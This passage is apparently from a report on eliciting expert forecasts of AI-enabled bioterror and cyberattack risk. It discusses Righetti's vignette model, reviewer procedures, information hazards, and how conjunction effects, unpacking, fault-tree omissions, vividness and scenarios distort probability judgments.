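O stays the same in this model because Righetti assumes that two effects of AI roughly cancel out. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who can succeed in the laboratory without AI are exceptionally able, and so would probably do well at the rest of an attack. The additional people who succeed with AI would be less able on average, which would lower O, but help from the Ops Coach would raise it. An analyst who compared only the values of O before and after would wrongly conclude that the second vignette made no difference.

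The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. This is one reason to doubt that risk grows in proportion to the number of people with access to expert skills.

### What the reviewers did

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. Righetti chose the experts to represent different views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given good answers in its own survey. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work.

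Under the instructions in the report's appendix, reviewers were to spend about 10 minutes on quick initial estimates, two to four hours on the baseline, and only about 30 minutes on the AI scenarios, although the imagined capabilities were the least familiar part of the task. In that half hour, they were to adjust their earlier answers to fit the vignettes and give new overall forecasts. Reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning in a draft of the report, which he acknowledges gave them more information but risked anchoring them. People in the institute's larger survey had not seen his estimates.

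For each quantity, reviewers gave a low value that they expected the truth to fall below only 5% of the time, and a high value that they expected it to exceed only 5% of the time. The survey software multiplied their answers and showed them the result, and they then gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from it. Righetti circulated a summary of everyone's results and reasons, pointed out clear errors to the people who had made them, and let all the reviewers revise their answers.

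The instructions included familiar comparisons for very small probabilities, such as a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning in a year, and a warning about the "multiple-stage fallacy". In this fallacy, people underestimate the probability of a chain of events because they forget that each step's probability assumes success in the earlier steps. For example, an expert might give each of three steps a 10% chance, for a total of 0.1%. If anyone who managed the first step would have a 50% chance at each of the other two, the correct total would be 2.5%, which is 25 times higher.

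The reviewers' median probability of an epidemic was 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% with the Lab Coach and Ops Coach. Their increase is similar to Righetti's, but their probabilities are lower. One reviewer considered assuming that people would be more likely to attempt an attack in the AI scenario, but decided this was too speculative. Righetti's estimate includes this assumption and would fall to about 0.7% without it. The experts among the reviewers also expected a smaller increase than Righetti did in the number of capable people, from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI.

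The reviewers' comments show that they understood the vignettes in different ways. One thought that the Lab Coach, as described, could already do what the Virus Discovery vignette added. Another didn't change their forecast for Virus Discovery because an existing virus already met that vignette's standard. A third wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". This is a fair objection if the reviewer meant that success in a well-equipped trial wouldn't carry over to an attacker working alone. If they meant that AI could never produce the trial result, they rejected the vignette's premise instead of assuming it.

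Several reviewers also doubted that operational success was useful to estimate. One found it too closely connected with laboratory success to judge separately, but the Ops Coach vignette depends on distinguishing the two.

### Judging the whole outcome or its parts

The institute asked experts for only one number per vignette, which made it possible to ask about thirteen capabilities. An expert can take account of any path to an epidemic, including paths the researchers never thought of. But the number doesn't show how the expert reached it. Two experts might both answer 1.5%, one because AI would help many amateurs and the other because it would help a few professionals. They would disagree about which safeguards to adopt, and the survey results wouldn't show that disagreement.

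Righetti's approach does reveal such differences. At baseline, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk in his central estimates. With the Lab Coach and Ops Coach, science graduates account for about 60% of it. An analyst can also replace a single value when new evidence appears. For instance, after Active Site's trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 AI, an analyst could have changed L without asking anyone to reconsider the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

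Breaking the estimate into steps takes more work and creates more opportunities for error. One reviewer worried that the process would compound mistakes and admitted losing track of their own views. The reviewers' answers also became more uncertain as the estimates moved further from the laboratory. Their median low and high values differed by about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. A single judgment of the whole outcome contains the same uncertainty but doesn't show where it comes from.

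Dividing the estimate also creates a problem when an analyst combines people's answers. With the Lab Coach and Ops Coach, the six experts' median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Taken literally, these medians imply that the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people at baseline and fewer than 1.2 million with AI. The drop could be real, since some reviewers thought that attackers with less training would cause less harm per attack. But a group's medians can be inconsistent even when each member's answers are consistent, so the analyst should calculate deaths per epidemic for each expert before taking a median.

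The choice of outcome also affects how harmful a capability appears. Adding Virus Discovery raises Righetti's estimated probability of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, because the epidemics would be much deadlier. An epidemic that kills 200,000 people counts the same in the institute's question as one that kills 20 million, so a survey with that outcome could make Virus Discovery look almost harmless.

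The two studies' baselines, 0.15% and 0.3%, are close, but they measure different things. The institute's figure covers all attackers and, if it used the same definition as in its follow-up survey, accidental releases too. Righetti suggests that accidents may explain why his figure is lower. But his threshold of 10,000 deaths is a tenth of the institute's, which should make his figure higher. The studies also aren't independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey as evidence for his model and recruited some of its participants as reviewers. He had not seen the survey's median risk estimate when he made his own, so the agreement has some value, but less than agreement between two separate groups would.

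Righetti's reviewers made both kinds of judgment, and their overall estimates were mostly close to the model's results. This agreement is a weak test of the model because the reviewers had just seen those results. The quick estimates they made before reading the detailed evidence would be a better comparison.

### Staying concrete without spreading hazardous detail

Biosecurity experts need to know what an AI system can do, but a vignette that explained how to do it might help an attacker. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament kept one question about engineered pathogens out of the main event for this reason. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they asked about these risks in separate one-shot surveys instead. In such surveys, fewer people discuss dangerous ideas, but forecasters cannot question each other's assumptions.

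Righetti's vignettes mostly avoid the problem by describing results. A reader can understand "10 percentage points more graduates succeed" without knowing what the graduates did. For Virus Discovery, the expert team would work in a secure setting, and only the panel's verdict would have to be public. Similarly, the survey's test-based condition can refer to performance on a benchmark without reproducing the questions.

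Showing experts only a panel's verdict on a design makes it harder for them to judge how dangerous the capability is. Participants in the malware pilot knew what each exercise involved and could argue about whether it resembled a real attack, but a virologist who sees only the verdict has to trust the panel. If half of the designs the panel approves would fail, P(harm | panel approves) could be far lower than P(harm | the design works), so the vignette must specify which probability experts should estimate. One compromise would be to show approved experts the sensitive material and publish only the general description with their estimates.

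Even a study without technical detail can create an "attention hazard" by alerting people to a dangerous possibility. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges this risk in publishing evidence that AI enables people with little biological training to match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. It argues, however, that hiding the evidence would make it harder to develop safeguards before such abilities become widespread. Vignette surveys involve the same trade-off, since a ranking of AI capabilities by expected harm would help governments set priorities but could also show attackers which capabilities to look for.

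## How added detail changes probability judgments

The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic question specifies only an outcome, while Righetti's question specifies one path to it, an attack by people acting alone. A study could also list several paths, or ask about each step of a path separately. Experts may give quite different estimates of the same harm under these wordings, because added detail changes both an outcome's actual probability and how probable it seems.

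### Physicians and forecasters

Even specialists make the conjunction error of rating an outcome with an added detail as more probable than the outcome alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found it among physicians judging cases in their own field. In one problem they gave to 103 internists in and around Boston, a 55-year-old woman has a blood clot in the lung ten days after gallbladder surgery. The physicians ranked six possibilities by how likely she was to experience them. These included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom.

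Every patient with both symptoms has the paralysis, yet across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the pair as more likely than the single symptom. When the researchers asked 62 of them whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptom, 60 said they had not. A separate group of 24 physicians discussed their own errors. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

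Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Shortness of breath makes the description fit a typical patient with a clot better, so the whole description seems more likely. Another 32 physicians ranked the same symptoms by how representative they were of each condition, and their rankings matched the probability rankings almost perfectly.

The task in the second study of professionals was closer to estimating harm. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of events in 1983. One group's average estimate for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was 0.14%. The other group's average estimate for both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations was 0.47%. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates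 that differ by factors of ten.) The estimate for the narrower event was more than three times as high.

The real inconsistency is probably larger. If the forecasters thought that half of all breaks in relations would follow an invasion of Poland, then the 0.14% estimate for a break implies 0.07% for a break with an invasion. The 0.47% estimate for that combination is nearly seven times as high.

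Adding a cause to a scenario raises probability estimates most when people would not have thought of the cause themselves. Adding "a dramatic increase in oil prices" to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the forecasters' average only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this is because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of prices. In another experiment, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman, and they ranked "killed one of his employees" as less probable than killing an employee to stop them talking to the police. A new kind of attack with AI is also a cause that an expert might find plausible but not have thought of.

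Tversky and Kahneman also suggest how the forecasters' error might arise. It is easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded Poland than to judge the chance that both happen. The answer to the easier question is high, and it raises the other estimate. Vignette studies may encourage this mistake because experts are already assuming one set of facts. If the outcome includes a gang breaking into a software supplier, an expert may mistakenly treat the break-in as one of those facts.

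### How much the wording explains

Critics have argued that many apparent errors are sensible answers to a question that the researchers didn't mean to ask. For example, people might take the shorter statement to mean a break in relations without an invasion. That can't explain the forecasters' results because, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement. But using separate groups also means that no forecaster contradicted themselves. Forecasters may also have taken the mention of an invasion as a sign that whoever wrote the question had reason to expect one.

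In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) attribute the fallacy to the word "probability". They used Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, in which Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about social justice as a student. In one of the original tests, 85% of 142 students thought it more probable that Linda was both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

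In ordinary language, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. Readers also expect the information they receive to be relevant, and Linda's life story would be irrelevant if the question tested only logic. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich rank the statements, then explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Fifteen students made the conjunction error, and 12 of those gave the word no mathematical meaning. When the researchers instead asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, nobody made the error.

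The objection has less force for harm estimates than for Linda. The forecasters in Istanbul chose from a scale of percentages, where "plausible" was not an available answer. Tversky and Kahneman also found errors in choices between bets, where the word "probability" didn't appear. More important here, Hertwig and Gigerenzer also point out that the error rate for Linda is about 30 percentage points lower when people estimate numbers than when they rank statements. Since the physicians ranked their options, their 91% error rate is probably a poor guide to how often experts would make the error when giving numerical estimates in a survey.

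Asking people to count cases can reduce errors even when the question means the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they did both.

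In these counting experiments, however, each person saw both the broad and the narrow group and could notice that one contained the other. An expert who reads only one version of a harm question doesn't see that comparison. Kahneman and Hertwig tested this situation with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they gave each group of participants one description and asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the error to disappear with the clumsier wording "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

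The table gives the average answers in their three experiments, which differed in how many other descriptions people judged alongside the main one. The last column comes from *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a replication with 1,032 people.

| Of 100 people like Linda, how many are… | One other description | No others | Five others, ranked first | Replication, no others |
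|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the error only when people judged a single description, which neither side had predicted. Kahneman thinks that people given other descriptions compare them and so judge by resemblance, whereas they read a single description more carefully. Hertwig points out that the estimate for bank tellers was much lower in the experiment with five other descriptions than in the one with none, while the estimate for the "and are" wording hardly differed. The choice of other descriptions might therefore create or remove the effect.

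The replication counts against both explanations of that result, because people saw a single description and the clearer wording still roughly doubled the estimate. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested a second character from the original study, a rebellious craftsman called James, and found no error. People estimated that 18 in 100 were Republicans and that 15 or 16 were both Republicans and artists. In 2001, the results for James had also varied between experiments.

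Ambiguous language therefore explains some conjunction errors but not all of them, and the error depends heavily on the story. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, as they acknowledge, so their figures don't show how often it occurs in harm surveys. It is safest to assume that asking for numbers, or for cases out of 100, won't reliably prevent the error when each expert sees only the detailed version.

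### Support theory

Detail can also change an estimate without making the outcome broader or narrower. Unpacking, for example, replaces a general description of an event with a list of ways it could happen. "Cyberattacks close hospitals" and "ransomware, an attack on a shared supplier or any other cyberattack closes hospitals" cover the same events, so they have the same probability, but people often judge the second to be more probable.

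Tversky and Koehler explain this in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Listing the ways A could happen tends to increase s(A), because it reminds people of cases they had forgotten or makes those cases more prominent. Listing the ways B could happen increases s(B), which lowers the judged probability of A.

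Invented support values for the hospital question illustrate the effect. A is the closure of at least 20 emergency departments to ambulances, and B is every other possible outcome for the year.

| What the question lists | s(A) | s(B) | Judged probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 19 | 5.0% |
| Ways the harm could happen | 1.6 | 19 | 7.8% |
| Ways the harm could fail to happen | 1.0 | 25 | 3.8% |
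| Both | 1.6 | 25 | 6.0% |

The disaster might not happen if gangs chose other targets, hospitals restored their systems within hours, or attacks closed only a few hospitals. A question that describes three routes to disaster but groups every other outcome under "no such event" is therefore not neutral. Listing both sides doesn't necessarily restore the original estimate, because the result depends on how much support each list adds.

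The theory also predicts that when experts judge each route in a separate question, their estimates tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. This is because the support for a list is at most the sum of the support for its parts. An expert who gives the harm 5% might give ransomware 4%, a supplier attack 3% and all other attacks 2%, a total of 9%. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler write that this can happen because people judging one possibility lump the alternatives together, which weakens the alternatives' apparent support and makes that possibility seem more likely. In each of the three questions, the lumped alternatives include the other two routes.

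According to Tversky and Koehler, the excess is larger for probabilities than for frequencies. But unpacking can also affect estimates of quantities, such as the damage in a risk model. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel choices, unpacking significantly raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on switching.

In *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?*, Mandel (2005) found the same pattern for terrorism. People judged the risk of an attack to be higher when the description divided it into subtypes. Experts on AI misuse have a similar task, since they must also estimate the risk of a rare, deliberate act with many possible forms.

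None of this shows which estimate is more accurate. If an expert answers 5% to the short question and 8% to the one with the list, at least one figure must be wrong, but the list may have reminded the expert of routes they had overlooked or led them to give the named routes too much weight. Knowing how well people allow for possibilities that a question leaves out helps in judging which happened.

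### What people miss when a branch is missing

Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from a failure to the things that could cause it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied what happens when a tree leaves out some of the causes. Their main example was a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw this tree assigned about 8% of failures to the seventh branch.

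Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. These causes now belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the first group's answers, the probability of that category should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. People spread most of the missing probability over the causes still listed.

Russo and Kolzow tested several explanations for the puzzle in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They concluded that the main danger is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to can add to the problem.

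These results give some reason to think that short questions lead to estimates that are too low. If an expert on hospital networks doesn't think of an attack on a shared supplier, that route may contribute nothing to the estimate. But the results also cast doubt on lists that end in "any other cyberattack". That phrase makes the list logically complete, but it doesn't make the expert think of every attack it covers, so people may give those attacks far too little weight.

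Describing the whole tree, or some of its branches, in more detail had only small effects, but presenting one branch of causes as two separate branches made it seem more important. A survey that divides ransomware into four types but leaves espionage as one item may therefore make ransomware look like the bigger problem, regardless of what the experts know about either.

### Lists that lower an estimate

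Listing examples of an event does not always raise people's estimates of its probability. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples had no effect on the estimates, while listing unusual ones lowered them. This contradicts the simple version of support theory, in which mentioning a possibility can only add support.

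A plausible explanation is that people judge a category mainly by the examples they have in mind. The short description already makes them think of typical cases, so naming those changes little. Naming unusual cases draws their attention to weak examples and leaves the strong ones under "or any other". If a question about hospital closures listed only attacks through lifts, heating systems and car-park barriers, experts might give a lower estimate than if it listed no examples, even though ordinary ransomware would still count.

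An organiser can't assume that a longer list is the cautious choice. A list can remind experts of a serious route they had overlooked, in which case a higher estimate is probably an improvement. But exotic attacks on the list can make the whole outcome seem far-fetched. The organiser needs to know which routes the experts already have in mind, and can easily find out by asking them to write down the main ones before they see the list.

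### When a risk model understates the harm

A risk model can err in the opposite direction from a detailed story. If an attack needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of success, or about 11%. Few people would guess a figure that low after reading an account in which every step will probably work. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people generally judged the probability of two events happening together to be higher than the product of their own estimates.

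They also warn that scenarios favour a chain of likely steps over an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. If a harm could also come about through any of 20 independent routes, each with a 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 18% of the time. Together, these routes are more dangerous than the ten-step attack, but they make a much less convincing story.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the estimate for each step. Small errors compound, so if the true figure for each of the ten steps is 85% rather than 80%, the attack has a 20% chance of success, almost twice the model's answer. Experts may also estimate only the chance that a step succeeds at the first attempt. If attackers can make a second, independent attempt at every step, each step's chance rises from 80% to 96% and the whole attack's from 11% to 66%. Experts can also underestimate the attack's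 chance by forgetting that people who complete one step are likely to be good at the next, as Righetti explained when warning about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Murray and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If there are ten independent claims, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.5% confidence in each. This is a safeguard in a safety case, because a weak argument gets a low score, but in a model of an attack it can make a real danger look negligible if the model leaves out the attackers' second attempts and workarounds.

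Leaving a route out of a model gives it a probability of zero. If the ten-step attack is one of five independent routes and each of the others has a 5% chance, the overall chance of harm is 27%, but a model of the first route alone gives 11%. There are too many combinations of attacker, target and method to model them all, so Murray and colleagues build separate models for a selection meant to be representative. Their simulations carry the experts' uncertainty about each step through to the total, but they don't account for routes left out of the models.

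Omitting routes to harm can make an estimate of uplift too high or too low. In the invented model from the first section, expected damage was $4 million a year without AI and $9.6 million with it, an increase by a factor of 2.4. If omitted routes cause another $4 million of damage a year that AI doesn't affect, the true factor is 1.7. If AI instead makes possible a new route that causes $10 million of damage a year, the true factor is 4.9. The new route is harder to notice because it won't appear in the records of past attacks that help researchers choose their scenarios.

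An expert can overestimate the probability of an attack when reading it as a story and underestimate it when judging its steps. For example, an expert might read an account in which a gang chooses a company that supplies software to hospitals, breaks into it, sends ransomware out in an update, disables at least 20 hospitals, and keeps them from recovering for a day. The expert might give this attack a 4% chance in 2028, but then give the five steps 50%, 40%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 1.2%.

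Either figure could be the better one, so the expert can look for what explains the gap. Perhaps the break-in estimate assumed that the gang would try only one supplier. If the gang makes independent attempts at three, the chance of at least one break-in rises from 40% to 78%, and the product rises from 1.2% to 2.4%. If the expert finds no other reason to think the steps are more likely, the rest of the gap is probably due to the story's appeal.

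### Naming the path or only the outcome

The hospital question could take any of these forms, each following the same vignette:

- **Outcome only.** What is the probability that cyberattacks in 2028 force at least 20 US hospitals to turn ambulances away for more than a day?
- **Named path.** What is the probability that in 2028 a gang sends ransomware through a software supplier's update and so forces at least 20 US hospitals to turn ambulances away for more than a day?
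- **List of paths.** What is the probability that ransomware inside hospitals' own networks, an attack on a shared supplier, or any other cyberattack forces at least 20 US hospitals to do so in 2028?

The named path can't be more probable than the outcome, and the list has the same probability as the outcome. Experts who each see only one version may give estimates that break either rule. The table includes a fourth form, in which experts estimate each step of the named path.

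| Form of question | Harm it covers | Most likely error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | All paths | Too low, if experts forget a path | Total risk |
| Named path | One path | Too high, if the story is convincing | Judging a defence against that path |
| List of paths | All paths | Too high or too low, depending on the examples | Checking an estimate of total risk for forgotten paths |
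| Separate steps | One path | Too low, if the steps ignore second attempts and workarounds | Finding which steps AI makes easier |

Outcome-only wording is the better starting point for estimating total risk, because it doesn't favour the paths to harm that the organisers happened to think of. Experts can then read a list of paths, preferably one that also includes ways the harm might fail to happen, and revise their estimates. If the estimates change a lot, the experts' written reasons should show whether they learned something new from the list.

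Asking about one named path suits a narrower decision, such as whether to make software suppliers check their updates more carefully. That decision depends on how much harm comes through suppliers, which an estimate for all cyberattacks wouldn't show. But nobody should quote the answer as the total risk. It leaves out every other path and may exaggerate the named one, so it could be too low or too high.

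When researchers need both the total probability of a harm and the probability of one path to it, they can ask for the total first and then ask, "Of 100 cases in which this harm happens, how many follow this path?" An expert who answers 5% and then 40 cases has given the path a 2% chance. This wording rules out the conjunction error because no answer to the second question can make the path more probable than the harm. Like the most successful version of the heart-attack question, it also uses counts and makes the expert consider the broad event before the narrow one.

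The wording doesn't keep experts from forgetting other paths. An expert who hears about only one path will probably give it too many of the 100 cases, just as people gave too much weight to the branches left on the fault tree. It is better to have experts divide the 100 cases among several paths of similar breadth and any others they want to add.

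## Whether vivid or easily imagined scenarios seem more likely

A survey can describe a cyberattack on hospitals in flat technical terms, or as a story in which screens go black and nurses run for paper charts. If the story adds no facts, experts should give both versions the same probability. They may rate the story as more likely, however, because people tend to find events more likely when they can easily picture them.

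### Precision, concreteness and vividness

A writer can add detail to a question by making it more precise, more concrete or more vivid. Precision removes ambiguity, concreteness replaces general terms with particular people, places and acts, and vividness adds imagery and emotion. The table shows each change applied separately to the same vague outcome.

| Change | Wording | Effect on the event described |
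|---|---|---|
| None | Cyberattacks seriously disrupt US hospitals. | |
| More precise | Cyberattacks force at least 20 US hospitals to turn ambulances away for more than a day. | Settles which futures count |
| More concrete | Two brothers use ransomware to close the emergency department of a hospital in Ohio. | Leaves a tiny share of the original futures |
| More vivid | Cyberattacks seriously disrupt US hospitals, as screens go black and nurses run for paper charts. | Hardly changes it |

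The precise wording is hard to picture, and the vivid wording is as vague as the original. The changes should also affect estimates differently. Making an outcome more precise can raise or lower its probability, depending on what the reader had in mind before. A concrete outcome has to be less probable than the general one that contains it, as the previous section explained. Imagery alone should not change the estimate, although a reader might reasonably take dramatic language as a hint that the writer means something severe.

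Psychologists have often varied concreteness and vividness together. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes a widely used definition by Nisbett and Ross, in which vivid information is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the reader in time or space. Of the 37 experiments on attitudes that it reviews, 21 created the vivid version by making abstract material concrete. These experiments can't separate the effect of concrete details from the effect of imagery.

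### Imagining an event

Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily cases of it come to mind. This often works because common events leave more memories than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes a case easy to recall. For example, a consultant who has just spent a month restoring a hospital's computers after an attack will think of hospital attacks at once, but hospitals that weren't attacked had no reason to hire the consultant. People also judge likelihood by how easily they can imagine a case they have never seen, and experts can only imagine the cases when they judge a future AI system.

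Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough on its own to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined the previous year's college football champions having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, some students also explained the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference.

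Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1985 experiment in which people imagined having a disease. Imagining the symptoms made the disease seem more likely when they were easy to picture and less likely when they were hard to picture.

If the same is true of experts, they will tend to overrate familiar harms compared with strange ones. Most security specialists can picture a hospital locked out of its records, because it has happened. They would find it harder to picture thousands of AI agents quietly altering those records, and an organiser who asked them to imagine this might lower their estimate of how likely it is.

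Judgments of very unlikely events seem especially susceptible to this influence. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case where the defendant claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-million chance of a match implies about eight matching people in a city of eight million, but probably none in a town of 10,000. This effect may complicate the use of counts in harm surveys. Asking how many epidemics would occur in 1,000 years like 2028 invites experts to picture individual epidemics, while asking about a 0.3% risk does not.

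*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident in a possibility after imagining or explaining it. Koehler proposed that people doing these tasks temporarily assume the possibility is true, then ask how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they frame the whole problem around it, weigh evidence by its bearing on it, and look for information about it. They pay less attention to the alternatives, so their confidence in the possibility rises. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will have the same effect, even if the hypothesis is dully worded or hard to picture.

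### Imagining the condition and imagining the harm

A vignette is a task of this kind, but the expert is supposed to treat the condition as true. Greater confidence in the condition therefore doesn't make an estimate of harm given the capability worse, and it might help. In Zhao and colleagues' election experiment, students had to suppose that Clinton won one state, and they hardly changed their forecast for another. They might have changed it more if the description had made the supposition feel more real.

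That result is compatible with Carroll's. After reading a vignette, an expert could overestimate how likely the capability is and still underestimate its consequences.

Overrating the chance of a capability matters if the same expert also gives an unconditional forecast of harm. Suppose an expert gives the capability a 20% chance, and puts the chance of harm at 5% with it and 0.5% without it. The unconditional forecast should then be 1.4%. If the expert makes that forecast only after reading the vignette, and by then thinks the capability is 40% likely, the forecast will be 2.3%. The chance of harm with the capability is then 2.2 times the unconditional forecast instead of 3.6 times, so the capability looks less dangerous by comparison. Organisers can avoid this by asking for the unconditional forecast before anyone sees a vignette.

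The expert is not asked to assume that the harm occurs, so any confidence in the harm that vividness adds is an error. A story of the attack next to the question is therefore riskier than an equally detailed description of the AI system. Many vignettes mix the two by showing the system in the middle of a successful attack. An expert who reads about the system closing an emergency department has already imagined part of the outcome.

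### How strong the effect of vividness is

Psychologists have long doubted that vividness has any general effect. In a 1982 review, Taylor and Thompson called it "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola). But when Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students, they found that vivid messages shifted attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. A shift of 0.31 means that the average person who saw the vivid message ended up more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the plain one.

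The true effect may be smaller. Without the most extreme results, the two shifts fall to 0.17 and 0.22, which lowers the 62% to 57%. Experiments that found no effect may also have gone unpublished. Blondé and Girandola's plots of the results were lopsided, as they would be if such experiments were missing. They concluded that this bias was unlikely because a statistical test did not confirm it, but the test's p-values of 0.07 and 0.09 were close to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

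The kind of vividness may matter. Among experiments that measured intentions, those that used personal testimony tended to find larger effects, and those that made abstract material concrete tended to find smaller ones. Only five used testimony, and the overall comparison between methods was not statistically significant. The pattern is still a reason to be warier of a nurse's account of the night the computers failed than of a concrete list of the tasks an AI system can do.

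All these experiments measured persuasion, for example whether people liked a product or intended to stop smoking. Someone can decide to stop smoking without changing their estimate of the risk, so the averages are at best a rough guide to probability judgments.

People are also poor judges of whether vividness has swayed them. Blondé and Girandola cite two experiments in which readers found vivid messages more persuasive than plain ones, but their attitudes changed no more in response to the vivid messages. So a researcher can't tell how much a vignette will influence a panel from how gripping it seems. In another experiment they cite, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. An expert distracted by the details of a vignette could miss who has access to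 the system.

### Scenarios in forecasting

Businesses often use scenarios, or stories about possible futures, hoping to make planners less overconfident. Tetlock tried the method on political experts, who imagined ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. According to an Econlib summary (2006) of Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes in Canada added up to 158%. The exercise made the experts less accurate because they also raised their estimates for events that never happened.

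Some of this excess probably came from dividing the future into many specific branches, which support theory predicts will inflate the total even without any imagery. A harm survey could have the same problem without anyone noticing. Suppose an expert imagines every possible outcome and gives 8% to the harm and a total of 150% to everything else. An analyst who sees all the answers can divide each by 1.58, which reduces the harm to 5.1%. If the survey asked only about the harm, the analyst would see 8% and have no sign that it was inflated. Even with all the answers, rescaling is only a rough correction, because imagination may not have inflated every outcome equally.

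The experts who made the largest errors were specialists in the topic whom Tetlock calls foxes, meaning people who draw on many ideas and keep an open mind. They may know enough to make almost any story plausible. Experts committed to one big theory avoided the error because they dismissed the odd scenarios, although foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the book. This is a problem for recruiting a panel, because an open-minded specialist is usually the ideal participant.

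Scenarios can also affect how sure people feel. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. But the number and type of scenarios affected the ranges people gave around their forecasts. The IDEA procedure asks experts for both a range and their confidence in it, and these results suggest a scenario could affect the two answers differently.

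Analysts have often based long-range forecasts of energy use and carbon dioxide emissions on detailed storylines, usually without attaching probabilities. Their past projections have been consistently overconfident, though this doesn't prove that the storylines were to blame. But after reading a detailed account of one way emissions could become high, people find it harder to think of other ways. By contrast, Tetlock's experts considered so many scenarios that their probabilities became inconsistent with one another.

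### What happened when transport experts used scenarios

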